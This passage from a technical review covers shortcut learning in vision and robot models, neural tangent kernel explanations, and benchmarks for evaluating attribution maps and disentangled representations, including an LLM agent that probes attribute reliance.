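Reliance ranges from −1 for a model that uses only the core feature to 1 for a model that uses only the shortcut, which agrees with the shortcut rule everywhere and with the core rule half the time. In one setting, the shortcut is right 85% of the time and the core feature 90%, and the two features have a correlation of 0.6 within each label. The optimal classifier then gives the core feature about 2.5 times the weight of the shortcut, and a model counts as biased only if it relies on the shortcut more than this classifier does.

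When the core and shortcut features were both 90% predictive, networks relied more on whichever was more available. When the shortcut was amplified enough, they relied on it more than on the core feature even though it was less predictive. This bias was stronger in deeper networks, and stronger in networks with nonlinear units than in purely linear ones.

The same happened with pictures of a circle and a square whose colours encoded the two numbers. The researchers controlled availability by changing the shapes' sizes. ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, was biased towards the circle when the circle had four times the square's area, even if its colour was the poorer predictor. This may explain why networks so often use backgrounds, which usually fill more of the picture than the object.

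One test used Waterbirds, a set of images of birds pasted onto land or water scenes. As the background became more predictive in training, a network's accuracy on images where the bird type and background conflicted fell much faster than an optimal classifier's would. Shrinking the background or removing its colour made the network better at identifying the birds.

### The neural tangent kernel

A training step on one image also changes a network's output for other images, because they all pass through the same weights. The neural tangent kernel is a table of these influences. The entry for images x and x′ is the dot product of two gradients, each of which describes how the output for one image would respond to small changes in the weights:

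K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)

For a very wide network, the table hardly changes during training, which makes learning predictable. The outputs can be split into separate patterns across the training images, called eigenfunctions, each with an eigenvalue λ that sets how fast the network learns it. With squared error as the training objective, the error remaining in a pattern after time t is its initial error times e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate. If one pattern has an eigenvalue of 10 and another has 1, the second still has 63% of its initial error when the first has fallen to 1%.

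Hermann and colleagues used a simplified kernel to show that a network with ReLU units, the most common nonlinear kind, is biased towards available features, while a linear network is not. In their approximation, the ReLU network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of amplification and μ, so doubling a feature's amplification offsets halving its μ.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) studies a different source of shortcuts, the unequal number of training images of each kind. In Waterbirds, 95% of the waterbirds are on water and 95% of the landbirds are on land, so the images form two large clusters and two small ones. The paper proves that in a linear network, patterns aligned with large clusters have larger eigenvalues, provided the cluster centres are about equally far from zero. The network therefore learns these patterns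 first.

The preference remains after training ends. If the cluster centres are at right angles to each other, the final weight of a cluster's pattern has the size:

weight = πd / (v + πd²)

Here π is the cluster's share of the images, d is the distance of its centre from zero, and v is the average variance within clusters. With d = 1 and v = 0.5, a cluster with 45% of the images has a weight of 0.47 and one with 5% has a weight of 0.09, so the larger cluster counts about five times as much. With v = 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83. Imbalance therefore matters most when images within a cluster vary a lot. Lim and colleagues criticise earlier theory, including that of Hermann and colleagues, for assuming that images within a cluster vary little.

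The two results about linear networks don't conflict, because they use different standards. Lim and colleagues' formula describes the best linear fit to the training images. A network that follows it may rely heavily on a shortcut, but only because doing so improves the fit to those images. Hermann and colleagues ask whether a network gives extra weight to a feature just because it is easy to extract, and they needed nonlinear units to produce that effect.

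Lim and colleagues also tested a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and on celebrity portraits. They measured availability as the alignment between a set of labels and the patterns with large eigenvalues. Availability was higher for the shortcut labels than for the true ones, but they chose the shortcut labels by hand after looking at the network's predictions, which weakens this evidence. In a cleaner test on digits with a patch in the corner, enlarging the patch from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels increased its measured availability.

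A more general limit of the kernel account is that its patterns stay fixed, whereas real networks develop new features as they train. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) removes this restriction for one simple task, in which the core feature combines two inputs that are useless separately. It proves that the usual training method still learns the shortcut first.

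### A robot that follows the camera

The same test works for robots. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and returns movements. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) tied each group of tasks to a range of camera positions in training, then swapped the positions in testing. The correct task doesn't depend on the camera position, so a model that uses the position to choose a task will carry out the wrong one.

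*Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports this test on ten simulated tasks. In training, the model saw five tasks only from camera angles of 10° to 25° and the other five only from 55° to 70°. The swapped test showed it the first five from 70° and the other five from 10°. The "shortcut degree" is how often the model instead did a task that had been paired with that camera position in training.

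| Model | Success, training views | Success, new view between the ranges | Success, swapped views | Shortcut degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68% | 22% | 0% | 73% |
| Base model, more varied data | 82% | 10% | 2% | 69% |
| DILL without prediction | 50% | 62% | 62% | 3% |
| DILL | 66% | 62% | 58% | 5% |

The base model also performed poorly from a new camera position associated with neither group, so the shortcut doesn't fully explain its score of zero under swapped views. The shortcut degree is better evidence, because a robot failing for other reasons would rarely complete a task from the other group.

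Kim and colleagues' remedy, DILL, trains one encoder on clips that show the same events under different visual conditions, and another on clips that show different events under the same conditions. The robot model then learns to predict the first encoder's representation of what happens next and to keep the second encoder's information out of its own representation of the present. The version without prediction avoided the shortcut just as well, so most of the benefit seems to come from separating events from appearance. On a physical robot, DILL raised success under swapped views from 29.7% to 80.2% and reduced the shortcut degree from 47.2% to zero.

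Xing and colleagues found a simpler remedy in an experiment with a real robot arm, two cameras and two objects. When the views were swapped, the model's success rate was 0.2 and its shortcut degree was 0.6. After they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions, the success rate rose to 0.75 and the shortcut degree fell to 0, although the model had still never seen either of the original objects from the other camera. Variety alone is not enough, because in simulation, going from two camera positions to ten reduced success to zero when each task had its own position. The camera position then identified the exact task.

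### Do the data determine the right feature?

A model could fit Xing and colleagues' original two-object demonstrations equally well by following the instruction or by doing whatever was paired with the camera in use. This is the same ambiguity as in the training set where every cylinder was red, and more demonstrations with the same pairing would not remove it. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls such problems underspecified and notes that the right feature depends on the task a person has in mind.

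On this view, calling a feature "spurious" means that the designer did not want the model to use it. Bell and Wang reach a similar conclusion. One of their examples is an ImageNet photograph of an angler holding a tench. Only the fish counts as relevant, because "tench" is an available label and "angler" is not.

The feature a model should rely on also varies between fields. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (Şirin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies tissue samples, fabrics and other images in which texture is the relevant feature. A benchmark that counted every use of texture as an error would be misleading for such images.

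None of this affects the measurements. Park and colleagues' convolutional network followed texture on 88% of conflict images, regardless of which feature the designer intended it to use. That intention matters only for judging whether those answers were wrong.

The objection is also much weaker when the features are not equally predictive. If shape defines the label and texture matches shape in 95% of the training images, a network that uses shape makes fewer mistakes on those images. Şirin and colleagues found a practical case. They split images into components, from gradual changes in brightness to fine detail, removed some of the most gradual ones, and retrained the networks. Accuracy on ordinary test images rose by up to 10%. The original networks had relied on shading and similar cues although finer detail was more predictive, which is a fault even by the standard of the training data.

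When the features are equally predictive, choosing between them requires some other criterion. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) trains several models on the same data while forcing them to use different features, which at least exposes the ambiguity. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022) uses unlabelled images from the intended setting to learn several possible meanings of the labels, then picks one using a few new labels. People who know the task provide those labels, so the method gets the designer's intention from them rather than from the original data.

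The objection is therefore right about benchmarks in which the spurious feature always matches the label. In such a benchmark, low accuracy on conflict images shows which feature a network relies on, and researchers should report it as a feature preference. At lower match rates, they can also test whether the network relies on the less predictive feature more than an optimal classifier would.

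## Testing explanation methods against known effects

Attribution methods score each pixel or region of an image by its importance to a model's output, and usually show the scores as a heat map. Researchers can check the map by removing parts of a rendered object and measuring how much the output changes, or by making a model rely on a particular feature and checking whether the map shows that reliance.

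### Birds with removable parts

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, made a set of cartoon birds for the removal test. Each bird has a plain body and five parts, one each from 4 beaks, 3 kinds of eyes, 4 kinds of feet, 9 tails and 6 kinds of wings. The researchers drew 50 of the 2,592 possible combinations at random to be the species. The viewpoint, lighting and background objects vary at random. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images, and a human expert identified 97.4% of the test birds correctly.

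In half of the training images, the program removes a random number of parts, from none to all five. A bird without a tail may fit several species, so the network learns to divide its prediction equally among all species that have the remaining parts. The network has therefore already been trained on birds with missing parts when it is tested on them.

Explanation methods produce different kinds of output, so Hesse and colleagues convert each output into two common forms. The first is an importance score for each part. For a heat map, this is the sum of the pixel scores inside the part's outline. The second is a list of important parts, which are those with more than a share t of the total importance.

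The single-deletion score uses the importance scores. The tester removes one part at a time, records how far the network's score for the species falls, and compares the order of these drops with the order of importance that the method gave. With five parts, the rank correlation is:

ρ = 1 − (sum of squared differences in rank) / 20

Suppose the true order is tail, wings, beak, feet, eyes, and the method's order is wings, tail, beak, eyes, feet. Four parts are each one place off, so ρ = 1 − 4/20 = 0.8. The benchmark averages ρ over all test images and rescales it:

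single deletion = (1 + average ρ) / 2

A score of 1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 means no relationship, and 0 means that the method always has the order backwards.

The completeness checks use the list of important parts:

| Check | What the tester does | Ideal result |
|---|---|---|
| Known rule | Compares the list with the sets of parts that are enough to identify the species | The list covers a whole set |
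| Preservation | Removes every part not on the list | The label stays the same |
| Deletion | Removes every part on the list | The label changes |
| Distractibility | Finds the parts and background objects whose removal lowers the score by less than 5% | None are on the list |

A method that listed everything in the picture would do well on all of these except distractibility. The final completeness score therefore averages distractibility with the mean of the other three, so such a method would score only about 0.5.

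According to *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026), which still uses the benchmark, the protocol tries values of the threshold t from 1% to 50% and keeps the one that best balances the checks. The completeness scores therefore measure how a method performs with a well-chosen threshold, which someone looking at a heat map does not have.

Another test, contrastivity, checks whether an explanation changes with the label. The tester picks two other species that each share a different pair of parts with the bird. An explanation of the score for either species should give more importance to the pair that species shares with the bird than to the other pair.

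### Results for 24 combinations

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of explanation method and network. The table shows eight of them, with the single-deletion score converted back into an average rank correlation.

| Method | Network | Completeness | Single deletion | Rank correlation | Contrastivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | ViT-B/16 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| BagNet's own map | BagNet | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
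| Grad-CAM | VGG16 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | ResNet-50 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
| Integrated Gradients | VGG16 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.92 |
| Integrated Gradients | ResNet-50 | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.98 |
| Input × Gradient | ViT-B/16 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| ProtoPNet | ResNet-50 | 0.75 | 0.24 | −0.52 | 0.46 |

RISE repeatedly hides random areas of the image and records the output. Grad-CAM combines the coarse feature maps of a late layer. Input × Gradient multiplies each pixel's value by the output's sensitivity to it, and Integrated Gradients averages that sensitivity over a series of images from a blank one to the real one. BagNet is a network that classifies small patches separately and adds up the results, so its heat map is close to its calculation. That may be why it had the best overall score.

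Correctness was weak throughout. Of the 24 combinations, 21 have a single-deletion score, with a median of 0.65, which corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.30. The other three use LIME, which in this test only marks regions as important or unimportant and doesn't rank them. The published table lists their scores as 0, meaning "not defined", but these zeros still lower LIME's overall average. Methods often found the right parts without ranking them reliably. Hesse and colleagues suggest that either the methods are at fault or a heat map is too simple to describe what the network does.

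The design of the birds may be another reason. A species drawn at random has only about a one-in-three chance of differing from another of the 50 species in just one part. The other two thirds can still be identified when any single part is missing, so a network that had learned the training rule perfectly would give them the same probability whichever part was removed. The test uses the network's unscaled score, which can still fall, but many of the drops may be small. A rank correlation gives as much weight to a swap in the order of two tiny drops as to a swap between two large ones.

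Removing one part at a time can also miss reliance. If a network recognises a species by either its tail or its wings, removing only one changes nothing, so both seem unimportant. Preservation and deletion remove several parts together, so they can reveal this reliance. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that single deletion assumes a simplified model that processes each part separately.

The choice of network affects scores as much as the choice of method. Grad-CAM's single-deletion score was 0.75 on VGG16 but 0.55 on ResNet-50, although both are convolutional networks with at least 99% accuracy. Retraining a network changed single-deletion scores by up to 0.03, so this gap is too large to come from variation between training runs. Developers therefore can't choose a method from a ranking obtained on a different network.

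A method may also do well because it resembles the test. *Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) presents a method that measures the effect of removing parts, and FunnyBirds defines the right answer the same way. The paper therefore bases its main comparison on other changes to the birds, such as replacing a part's texture.

### Prototypes and swapped patches

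ProtoPNet explains a label by matching patches of the image with similar patches from training images, called prototypes. Its single-deletion score of 0.24 means that it tended to rank parts in the reverse of their true order of importance. Imprecision alone would have given a score near 0.5. ProtoPNet does not score parts itself, so Hesse and colleagues derived the scores from boxes around the patches. They advise caution in comparing different types of explanation for this reason.

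A more direct check of 1,000 patches avoids the conversion. Only 510 of the patches touched the same type of part as the matching prototype. About 26% touched no part of the bird, and 18.5% covered four or five parts, so a claim that "this looks like that" often had no clear meaning. *ProtoQuant* (2026) reports the best FunnyBirds results among the prototype methods it compared, which suggests that some of these faults are specific to ProtoPNet.

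Hesse and colleagues also tested a method that looks for patches that would change the label if swapped between two birds. For birds that differed in about four parts, each explanation included an average of 2.6 to 2.8 swaps between unrelated areas. One explanation swapped the area around one bird's eye with the other bird's neck.

### Silhouettes, curves and tables

In September 2026, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the removal test to binary images, time series and tables of numbers. For the binary images, they turned the birds into white silhouettes on black, and removed a part by setting its pixels to black. They kept 47 of the 50 species because some differed only in colour. A ResNet-50 classified the silhouettes with an F1 score of 0.89 (F1 combines precision and recall).

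The tests covered nine methods, six of them on the silhouettes. Similarity measures how much a method's map overlaps with the map of true effects, where 1 is a perfect match. The ranking score measures how well the method's map separates important pixels from randomly chosen ones, where 0.5 is chance.

| Method | Similarity | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.380 | 0.510 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.380 | 0.555 |
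| Gradient | 0.378 | 0.500 |
| RISE | 0.343 | 0.573 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.342 | 0.848 |
| LIME | 0.293 | 0.932 |

No method came close to a full match, and the two measures rank the methods in nearly opposite orders. LIME and KernelSHAP first divide the image into regions, which separates the bird from the background. This separation is enough for a high ranking score, but it does not show which part of the bird mattered. The other methods' similarity scores vary so much between images that the small differences in the similarity column mean little.

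Some of the results may also depend on the settings. RISE used 600 random masks, compared with 6,000 in the original FunnyBirds setup, and KernelSHAP used only 25 samples. Removing a part is also less clean in silhouettes than in the coloured images. An eye inside the outline of the head is invisible in a silhouette, and setting its pixels to black makes a hole instead of a bird without eyes.

For time series, Miró-Nicolau and colleagues traced each bird's outline and recorded its distance from the centre. RISE did best, with a similarity of 0.522, and KernelSHAP scored 0.007. For tables, the plain gradient scored 0.980 and no other method exceeded 0.784. But the table test defined the true effect of a number as the change in output after lowering that number by one hundredth of its range. A gradient is the rate of change for a very small step, so the method and the test measure almost the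 same thing. The methods might rank differently if the test changed each number by a large amount.

### A watermark on cats and dogs

The removal test shows how well a method describes an ordinary network. Developers often want to know only whether a heat map will reveal a shortcut. A well-known 2019 example suggested that it would. Lapuschkin and colleagues applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to a classifier of horses and cars, and the map highlighted a photographer's watermark that was more common in one class.

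In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) added the comparison that this example lacked. They made three versions of a collection of 4,800 cat photographs and 4,800 dog photographs. In the confounded version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a pale, translucent watermark. In the balanced version, half of each had it. The third version had no watermarks. They trained small convolutional networks on each version and tested every network on all three.

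The table gives the AUROC multiplied by 100. This is the percent chance that a random dog image gets a higher "dog" score than a random cat image, so random guessing would give 50.

| Training images | Confounded test | Balanced test | Test without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| Without watermarks | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The network trained on confounded images (top row) used the watermark as a shortcut and lost 13 points when the watermark stopped predicting the class. The network trained on balanced images did about equally well on all three tests.

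Clark and colleagues then made a copy of every test image with the watermark and applied five attribution methods to both versions. They divided the average importance of the watermark's pixels by the average for the whole image, so a value of 1 means that the watermark got no special attention. For images without it, the same area scored between 1.0 and 1.2. The values for images with it, averaged here over cats and dogs, were:

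| Method | Confounded training | Balanced training | Training without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.37 | 1.29 | 1.77 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.85 | 1.68 | 2.38 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.83 | 1.67 | 2.32 |
| LRP-ε | 1.91 | 1.71 | 2.25 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.03 | 1.70 | 3.03 |

A simple edge-detection filter, which does not use the network, scored 1.69. The presence of the watermark in the test image explained 45% to 67% of the variation in importance (R²). Whether the network was trained on confounded or balanced data explained at most 3%. The researchers conclude that the methods respond mainly to salient structure in the image, such as bright areas and sharp edges, and that what the network learned plays a minor role.

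A second study used brightness instead of a watermark. Clark and colleagues darkened half of the animal pictures in a training set and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. The resulting network's AUROC fell from 96.8 to 64.3 when brightness no longer predicted the class. Darkness and brightness were equally informative, but four of the five methods gave the lightness values more importance in bright images and less in dark ones. They did the same for networks trained without altered brightness.

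### Does the network really play no role?

Every method assigned watermarks the most importance for the network trained without them. The watermarks may still affect that network's output, since its AUROC fell from 89.8 on clean images to 84.7 on the confounded test, and from 89.7 to 83.6 in a version of the experiment with watermarks in random positions. But if the scores should reflect what a network learned about the class, they seem wrong here, because the watermarks carried no information for this network.

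Part of the loss could come from the watermark hiding some of the animal. But the confounded and balanced tests both have watermarks on half their images, so hiding should cause about the same loss in each. The further loss on the confounded test, from 87.1 to 84.7, suggests that the watermark also pushed images towards "cat" more often than towards "dog". Explanations that give the watermark high importance may therefore describe this network correctly. Balanced training, which removed nearly all of the effect on accuracy, also gave the lowest importance under all five methods. When the researchers compared these two kinds of network, the type of training explained between 10% and 33% of the variation, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the network hardly matters.

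The comparison between confounded and balanced training is stronger evidence for Clark and colleagues. One network depended heavily on the watermark, while the watermark barely affected the other's accuracy. Yet Integrated Gradients gave 1.85 for the first and 1.68 for the second, a difference too small for anyone to tell the networks apart by looking at a few heat maps.

The analysis may have made the methods look worse than they are by using absolute values, which kept positive and negative scores from canceling. If a network has learned to ignore the watermark by letting some of the watermark's pixels raise the "dog" score and others lower it, the effects may sum to zero while their absolute values have a large sum. Signs were informative in FunnyBirds, where using absolute values for Integrated Gradients lowered contrastivity on all three networks, for example from 0.91 to 0.74 on the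 transformer.

The other choice is the reference image. For Integrated Gradients, this is normally an image in which every value is zero, so a pixel whose value is zero always gets zero importance. In the usual encoding, zero is black, and a pale watermark is far from the reference. Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with inverted values, so that zero meant white. The pictures and the networks' accuracy were practically the same, but under Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε the watermark now made its area less important instead of more. The effect also reversed under Integrated Gradients for the confounded and balanced networks. The maps therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of encoding. They also did not measure the effect of adding a watermark, because the comparison was with a blank picture instead of the same photograph without the watermark.

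The study did not measure how much each network's score changed between the two versions of a test image. The researchers had made these pairs, so they could have compared each heat map with the watermark's actual effect. Without that comparison, the study does not establish that the heat maps are independent of the network. The results still show that a bright watermark on a heat map is poor evidence of a shortcut, since the watermark appeared just as clearly for networks that had no shortcut.

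### Comparing networks and shortcut strengths

One way to rule out salience is to keep the test images the same and change only the network. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) does this with a patch that causes networks trained with it to classify photographs of ships as dogs. The paper's method traces each error through the training images that influenced it to pixels in the test image. As the patch became more common in training, a larger share of the most important pixels fell inside it. The patch was equally conspicuous each time, so its visibility cannot explain the increase.

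*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) turns such comparisons into a statistical test. It divides the images into blocks, ranks the blocks by importance for each of three models, and compares the rankings over the whole dataset. A block that ranks high for all three models therefore does not stand out.

Other methods fail when researchers vary the strength of a shortcut. *Hide and Seek* (2026) adds a shortcut to images at four different rates. As a classifier comes to depend on the shortcut, its accuracy on images without it falls, and the importance assigned to the real concepts in the image should fall too. But that importance rose for one version of PCBM, a method that uses concept directions like those that caused TCAV's errors. On celebrity portraits, the correlation between the importance of real concepts and accuracy was −0.84.

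Tests with planted shortcuts also need the right control. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) tests a method for classifiers that use both pictures and text. The method flagged every image shortcut and 73.8% of text shortcuts, with no false alarms on inputs without a shortcut. The area it highlighted overlapped with the planted one by 97% on handwritten digits and 84% on medical images. However, the inputs without a shortcut also had no planted mark. Testing the method on a network that ignores a mark in the input, as in Clark's balanced condition, would show whether it detects reliance on the mark or only the mark's presence.

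### An agent that looks for reliance

A heat map can at best show which parts of an image a model used. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) aimed to describe what a model relies on in words, such as "detects benches better on a beach". They built 130 models whose reliance on particular attributes was known. The models covered 18 kinds of reliance, including five colours, six settings, two materials, and the age and gender of a person in the picture.

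Each model combines two existing networks, an object detector and a second network that checks for the chosen attribute, instead of being trained on biased images. For example, the combined model returns the detector's full score if the picture shows a bench on a beach, and a reduced score if the bench is somewhere else. The paper is inconsistent about how the strength setting is used in the calculation, but in its results, 0.9 means strong reliance on the attribute and 0.5 means weaker reliance.

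This avoids the risk that a network may not learn the shortcut its designers planted during training. But the answer is only as reliable as the second network's ability to recognise a beach. The rule is also simpler than what a trained network is likely to learn.

The agent is a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools for generating and editing images. It proposes an attribute, tests it by changing pictures, and writes a conclusion. Another copy of the language model then writes descriptions of ten images that should score high if the conclusion is right and ten that should score low. If the two groups' scores don't differ enough, the agent starts again with the failed predictions as evidence. Most runs ended after two to four rounds, and a full ten rounds cost about $3.

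Li and colleagues compared the agent with three simpler systems, including one that ran the same kind of experiments without checking its conclusion. GPT-4 judged which description was closer to the true one, and chose the agent's about 60% of the time when reliance was strong. This is a modest advantage, since equally good descriptions would each be chosen 50% of the time, and it doesn't show how often the agent was right.

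Of ten extra models, five responded fully only when two attributes were both present, such as a wooden bench on a beach. The agent found both attributes in four of these. The other five models needed only one of the two attributes, and the agent found both in one of them. The simpler agent never found both. One model responded to benches that were wooden or on a beach, but the main agent reported that it preferred traditional park benches in natural settings. The agent probably stopped too early in such cases because one attribute was enough to explain the high scores. These results are for a language model from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

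The agent also depends on its image generator. When asked for a person wearing a tie, the generator almost always drew a man. Li and colleagues varied this bias while the agent tested a tie detector that relied on a man being present. The agent found the reliance every time, but it needed more rounds when the generator favoured men, because the agent then saw few pictures that could prove it wrong.

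The agent then examined two widely used models. It concluded that YOLOv8, an object detector, relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians, and that CLIP, which matches images with text, relied on classrooms to recognise teachers. On real photographs, the average pedestrian score was 0.49 with a crosswalk and 0.07 without one. The teacher scores were much closer, at 0.25 with a classroom and 0.23 without one. Because these are selected photographs and not counterfactual pairs, other differences between the scenes may account for part of either gap.

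### Shapes on busy backgrounds

Most photographs come with no known correct heat map, so developers judge heat maps by indirect measures. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) used synthetic images to test these measures on class activation maps (CAMs), the family that includes Grad-CAM. A class activation map is a weighted sum of a layer's feature maps, with negative values set to zero.

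The researchers placed circles, squares and triangles, either filled or empty, on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The shapes vary in colour, size, angle and position. All six classes have the same mix of backgrounds, and the test backgrounds do not appear in training. The networks reached about 99% accuracy, so the researchers treated the shape's pixels as the correct explanation map. They then checked which measures gave higher scores to maps that resembled it.

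Average Drop, a widely used measure, did worst. It multiplies the image by the heat map and records how much the network's confidence falls. A smaller fall counts as better, so a map that marks every pixel as fully important gets a perfect score because it leaves the image unchanged. An older combined measure, ADCC, is meant to prevent this by also rewarding small maps and maps that stay the same when the method runs again on the masked image. It combines the three results using their harmonic mean.

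Domeniconi and colleagues found that a simple map containing no information about the network can score well on both measures. The map has the value 0.5 almost everywhere, so it only dims the picture. If the network still recognises the dimmed picture and the map stays the same, the harmonic mean is 3 / (1/1 + 1/0.5 + 1/1) = 0.75.

ROAD, another measure, was less likely to give a poor map a good score. It replaces the pixels the map ranks as most important first in one run and the least important first in another, then compares the network's confidence. With a good map, confidence falls quickly in the first run and slowly in the second. ROAD depends only on the order of the pixels, so it gives the same score to a sharp map and a blurred one with the same order. The researchers therefore replaced Average Drop with ROAD in the combined measure. The result, ARCC, agreed best with the correct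 maps.

The researchers assumed that the correct maps show what the networks used, but did not intervene on the shapes to confirm it. High accuracy and uninformative backgrounds make reliance on the background unlikely, but a network might recognise a triangle from one corner. To distinguish an empty circle from a filled one, it may also have to check the area inside, where the background shows through. If the correct map includes only the outline, a method that correctly highlights the inside is penalised. Domeniconi and colleagues repeated the comparison on FunnyBirds, where the right answer comes largely from measuring the effect of removing parts of the image. ARCC and ROAD were about equally good there, and Average Drop again did worst, so the case against Average Drop does not depend on the assumption about the shapes.

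## Testing whether a representation separates the factors

A vision model can encode an image as a list of numbers, each called a latent dimension. When a benchmark's generating factors are known, testers can check in two ways whether the code separates them. If they change one factor in the image, only the dimensions that belong to that factor should change. They can also change those dimensions and decode the result into an image, which should differ from the original only in that factor.

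Suppose one dimension of a representation encodes an object's size and another its colour. If the program re-renders a red cube in blue, the colour dimension should change and the size dimension should stay the same. If the tester instead changes the value of the colour dimension and generates an image from the edited representation, the cube should have a different colour and the same size. The second check needs a model that can generate images, so most of this work uses variational autoencoders.

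### Why training does not separate the factors by itself

Training rewards a variational autoencoder for decoding each code into an image that resembles the encoder's input, and for producing codes that follow a simple distribution, usually a bell curve with the same width in every direction. The β-VAE, a common variant, gives more weight to the second goal.

Neither goal requires the code to store the factors separately. Suter and colleagues point out that scrambling the code reversibly doesn't change the reconstructions, because the decoder can unscramble it first. The bell curve does little to separate the factors, since rotating it leaves it unchanged. A code that stores size and colour separately can therefore fit the images no better than one that stores their sum and difference.

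Other variants, such as FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and DIP-VAE, push the dimensions towards statistical independence. This suits a full grid, where the factors are independent, better than it suits confounded images. Large objects never appear in CANDLE's hall, for example, so a dimension that tracked size and one that tracked the scene would have to be statistically dependent. A method that forces them to be independent has to distort at least one of them.

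### The interventional robustness score

For the first check, Suter and colleagues defined the interventional robustness score. To test whether a dimension encodes size and nothing else, the tester takes four steps:

1. Fix the size, and average the dimension over all values of the other factors.
2. Keep the size fixed, set the other factors to particular values, and record how far the dimension moves from that average. Keep the largest move that any setting causes.
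3. Average these largest moves over all sizes, weighted by how common each size is.
4. Divide by the largest distance between the dimension and its overall average when every factor is free to change, and subtract the result from 1.

A score of 1 means that no other factor changes the dimension, and 0 means that fixing the size does not make the dimension any more stable.

For example, let size s be −1, 0 or 1 and colour h be −1 or 1, with all six combinations equally common, and let the dimension be z = s + 0.2h. With size fixed, colour moves z by 0.2 from its average for that size. With nothing fixed, z can be up to 1.2 from its overall average of 0, so the score for size is 1 − 0.2/1.2 = 0.83. With colour fixed, size can move z by up to 1 from its average for that colour, so the score for colour is 1 − 1/1.2 = 0.17. The higher score for size indicates that the dimension mainly encodes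 size.

The score uses the largest move because an average can hide a rare but serious disturbance. Suter and colleagues trained five models with ten dimensions each on dSprites. One dimension of the DIP-VAE varied almost linearly with the object's size. It ranked in the top 18% of the 50 dimensions on a measure of how useful each is for predicting a single factor, and in the top third on a measure of shared information. But moving or rotating the object could change it considerably, and its robustness was in the bottom 4%. A robot that used this dimension to judge size would usually be right but occasionally far off.

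The measures also disagreed about whole models. β-TCVAE had the best robustness score, 0.72, but the worst score for predictive usefulness, 0.16. The two scores disagree partly because β-TCVAE left several dimensions almost unused. The usefulness measure counts every dimension equally, while the robustness score gives little weight to dimensions that hardly vary.

### When combinations are missing

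On a full grid, the tester can look up every image needed for the score. On other sets, Suter and colleagues estimate the score with the adjustment formula, which works only if the necessary combinations of factors occur in the images.

Reddy and colleagues showed that a robustness score can be misleadingly high when the images do not include every combination of factors. In their small dataset, every cylinder is red, every cone green and every cube blue. Four different models all had a robustness score of 0.99, yet each encoded shape and colour in the same dimension. Once the tester fixes the shape, there is no other colour to try, so the calculation cannot detect any effect of colour on that dimension. Reddy and colleagues take this as a weakness of the score, but it is more exactly a weakness of estimating the score from existing images, because a tester who rendered a green cylinder could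 see the dimension's value change.

Partial confounding seems to have the same effect, but milder. On the full dSprites grid, β-VAE scored 0.49, FactorVAE 0.44 and DIP-VAE 0.12. After training on the version with small squares at the top left and large hearts at the bottom right, they scored 0.63, 0.57 and 0.51. The scores probably rose because the smaller set has fewer combinations that could disturb a dimension, not because confounding helped the models to separate the factors.

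### Unconfoundedness

Reddy and colleagues proposed two further measures along with CANDLE. The first, unconfoundedness, asks whether different factors have different dimensions. The tester chooses how many dimensions to assign to each factor, uses the robustness calculation to pick them, and compares the resulting sets:

unconfoundedness = 1 − average over all pairs of factors of (dimensions in both sets / dimensions in either set)

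The fraction is called the Jaccard similarity. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common.

Suppose shape has dimensions {1, 2}, colour has {2, 3} and size has {4}. Shape and colour share one dimension out of three, so their similarity is 1/3. The other two pairs share nothing. The average is (1/3 + 0 + 0)/3 = 1/9, and unconfoundedness is 1 − 1/9, or about 0.89.

This is a high score for a code in which two of the three factors share a dimension. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that scores tend to cluster near 1, and recommend using them to compare models instead of reading them as absolute values.

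The measure allows several dimensions to represent one factor. This makes sense for an angle, which a model may store as a sine and a cosine so that 359° and 0° get similar codes.

### Counterfactual generativeness

The second measure covers the other direction, from the code to the image. It relies on the average causal effect of a latent dimension Z on the generated image X, which compares setting Z to a value α with setting it to a baseline α*:

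average causal effect = E[X | do(Z = α)] − E[X | do(Z = α*)]

The arXiv text of the CANDLE paper has α* in both terms of the formula, which would make every effect zero. This is a misprint, since the next formula, for individual effects, has the correct subtraction.

An image is not a single number, so Reddy and colleagues use a separate classifier to read the factor from it. For a red sphere on a beach, the test of colour goes like this:

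1. Encode the image, decode it without any change, and record the classifier's probability for "red".
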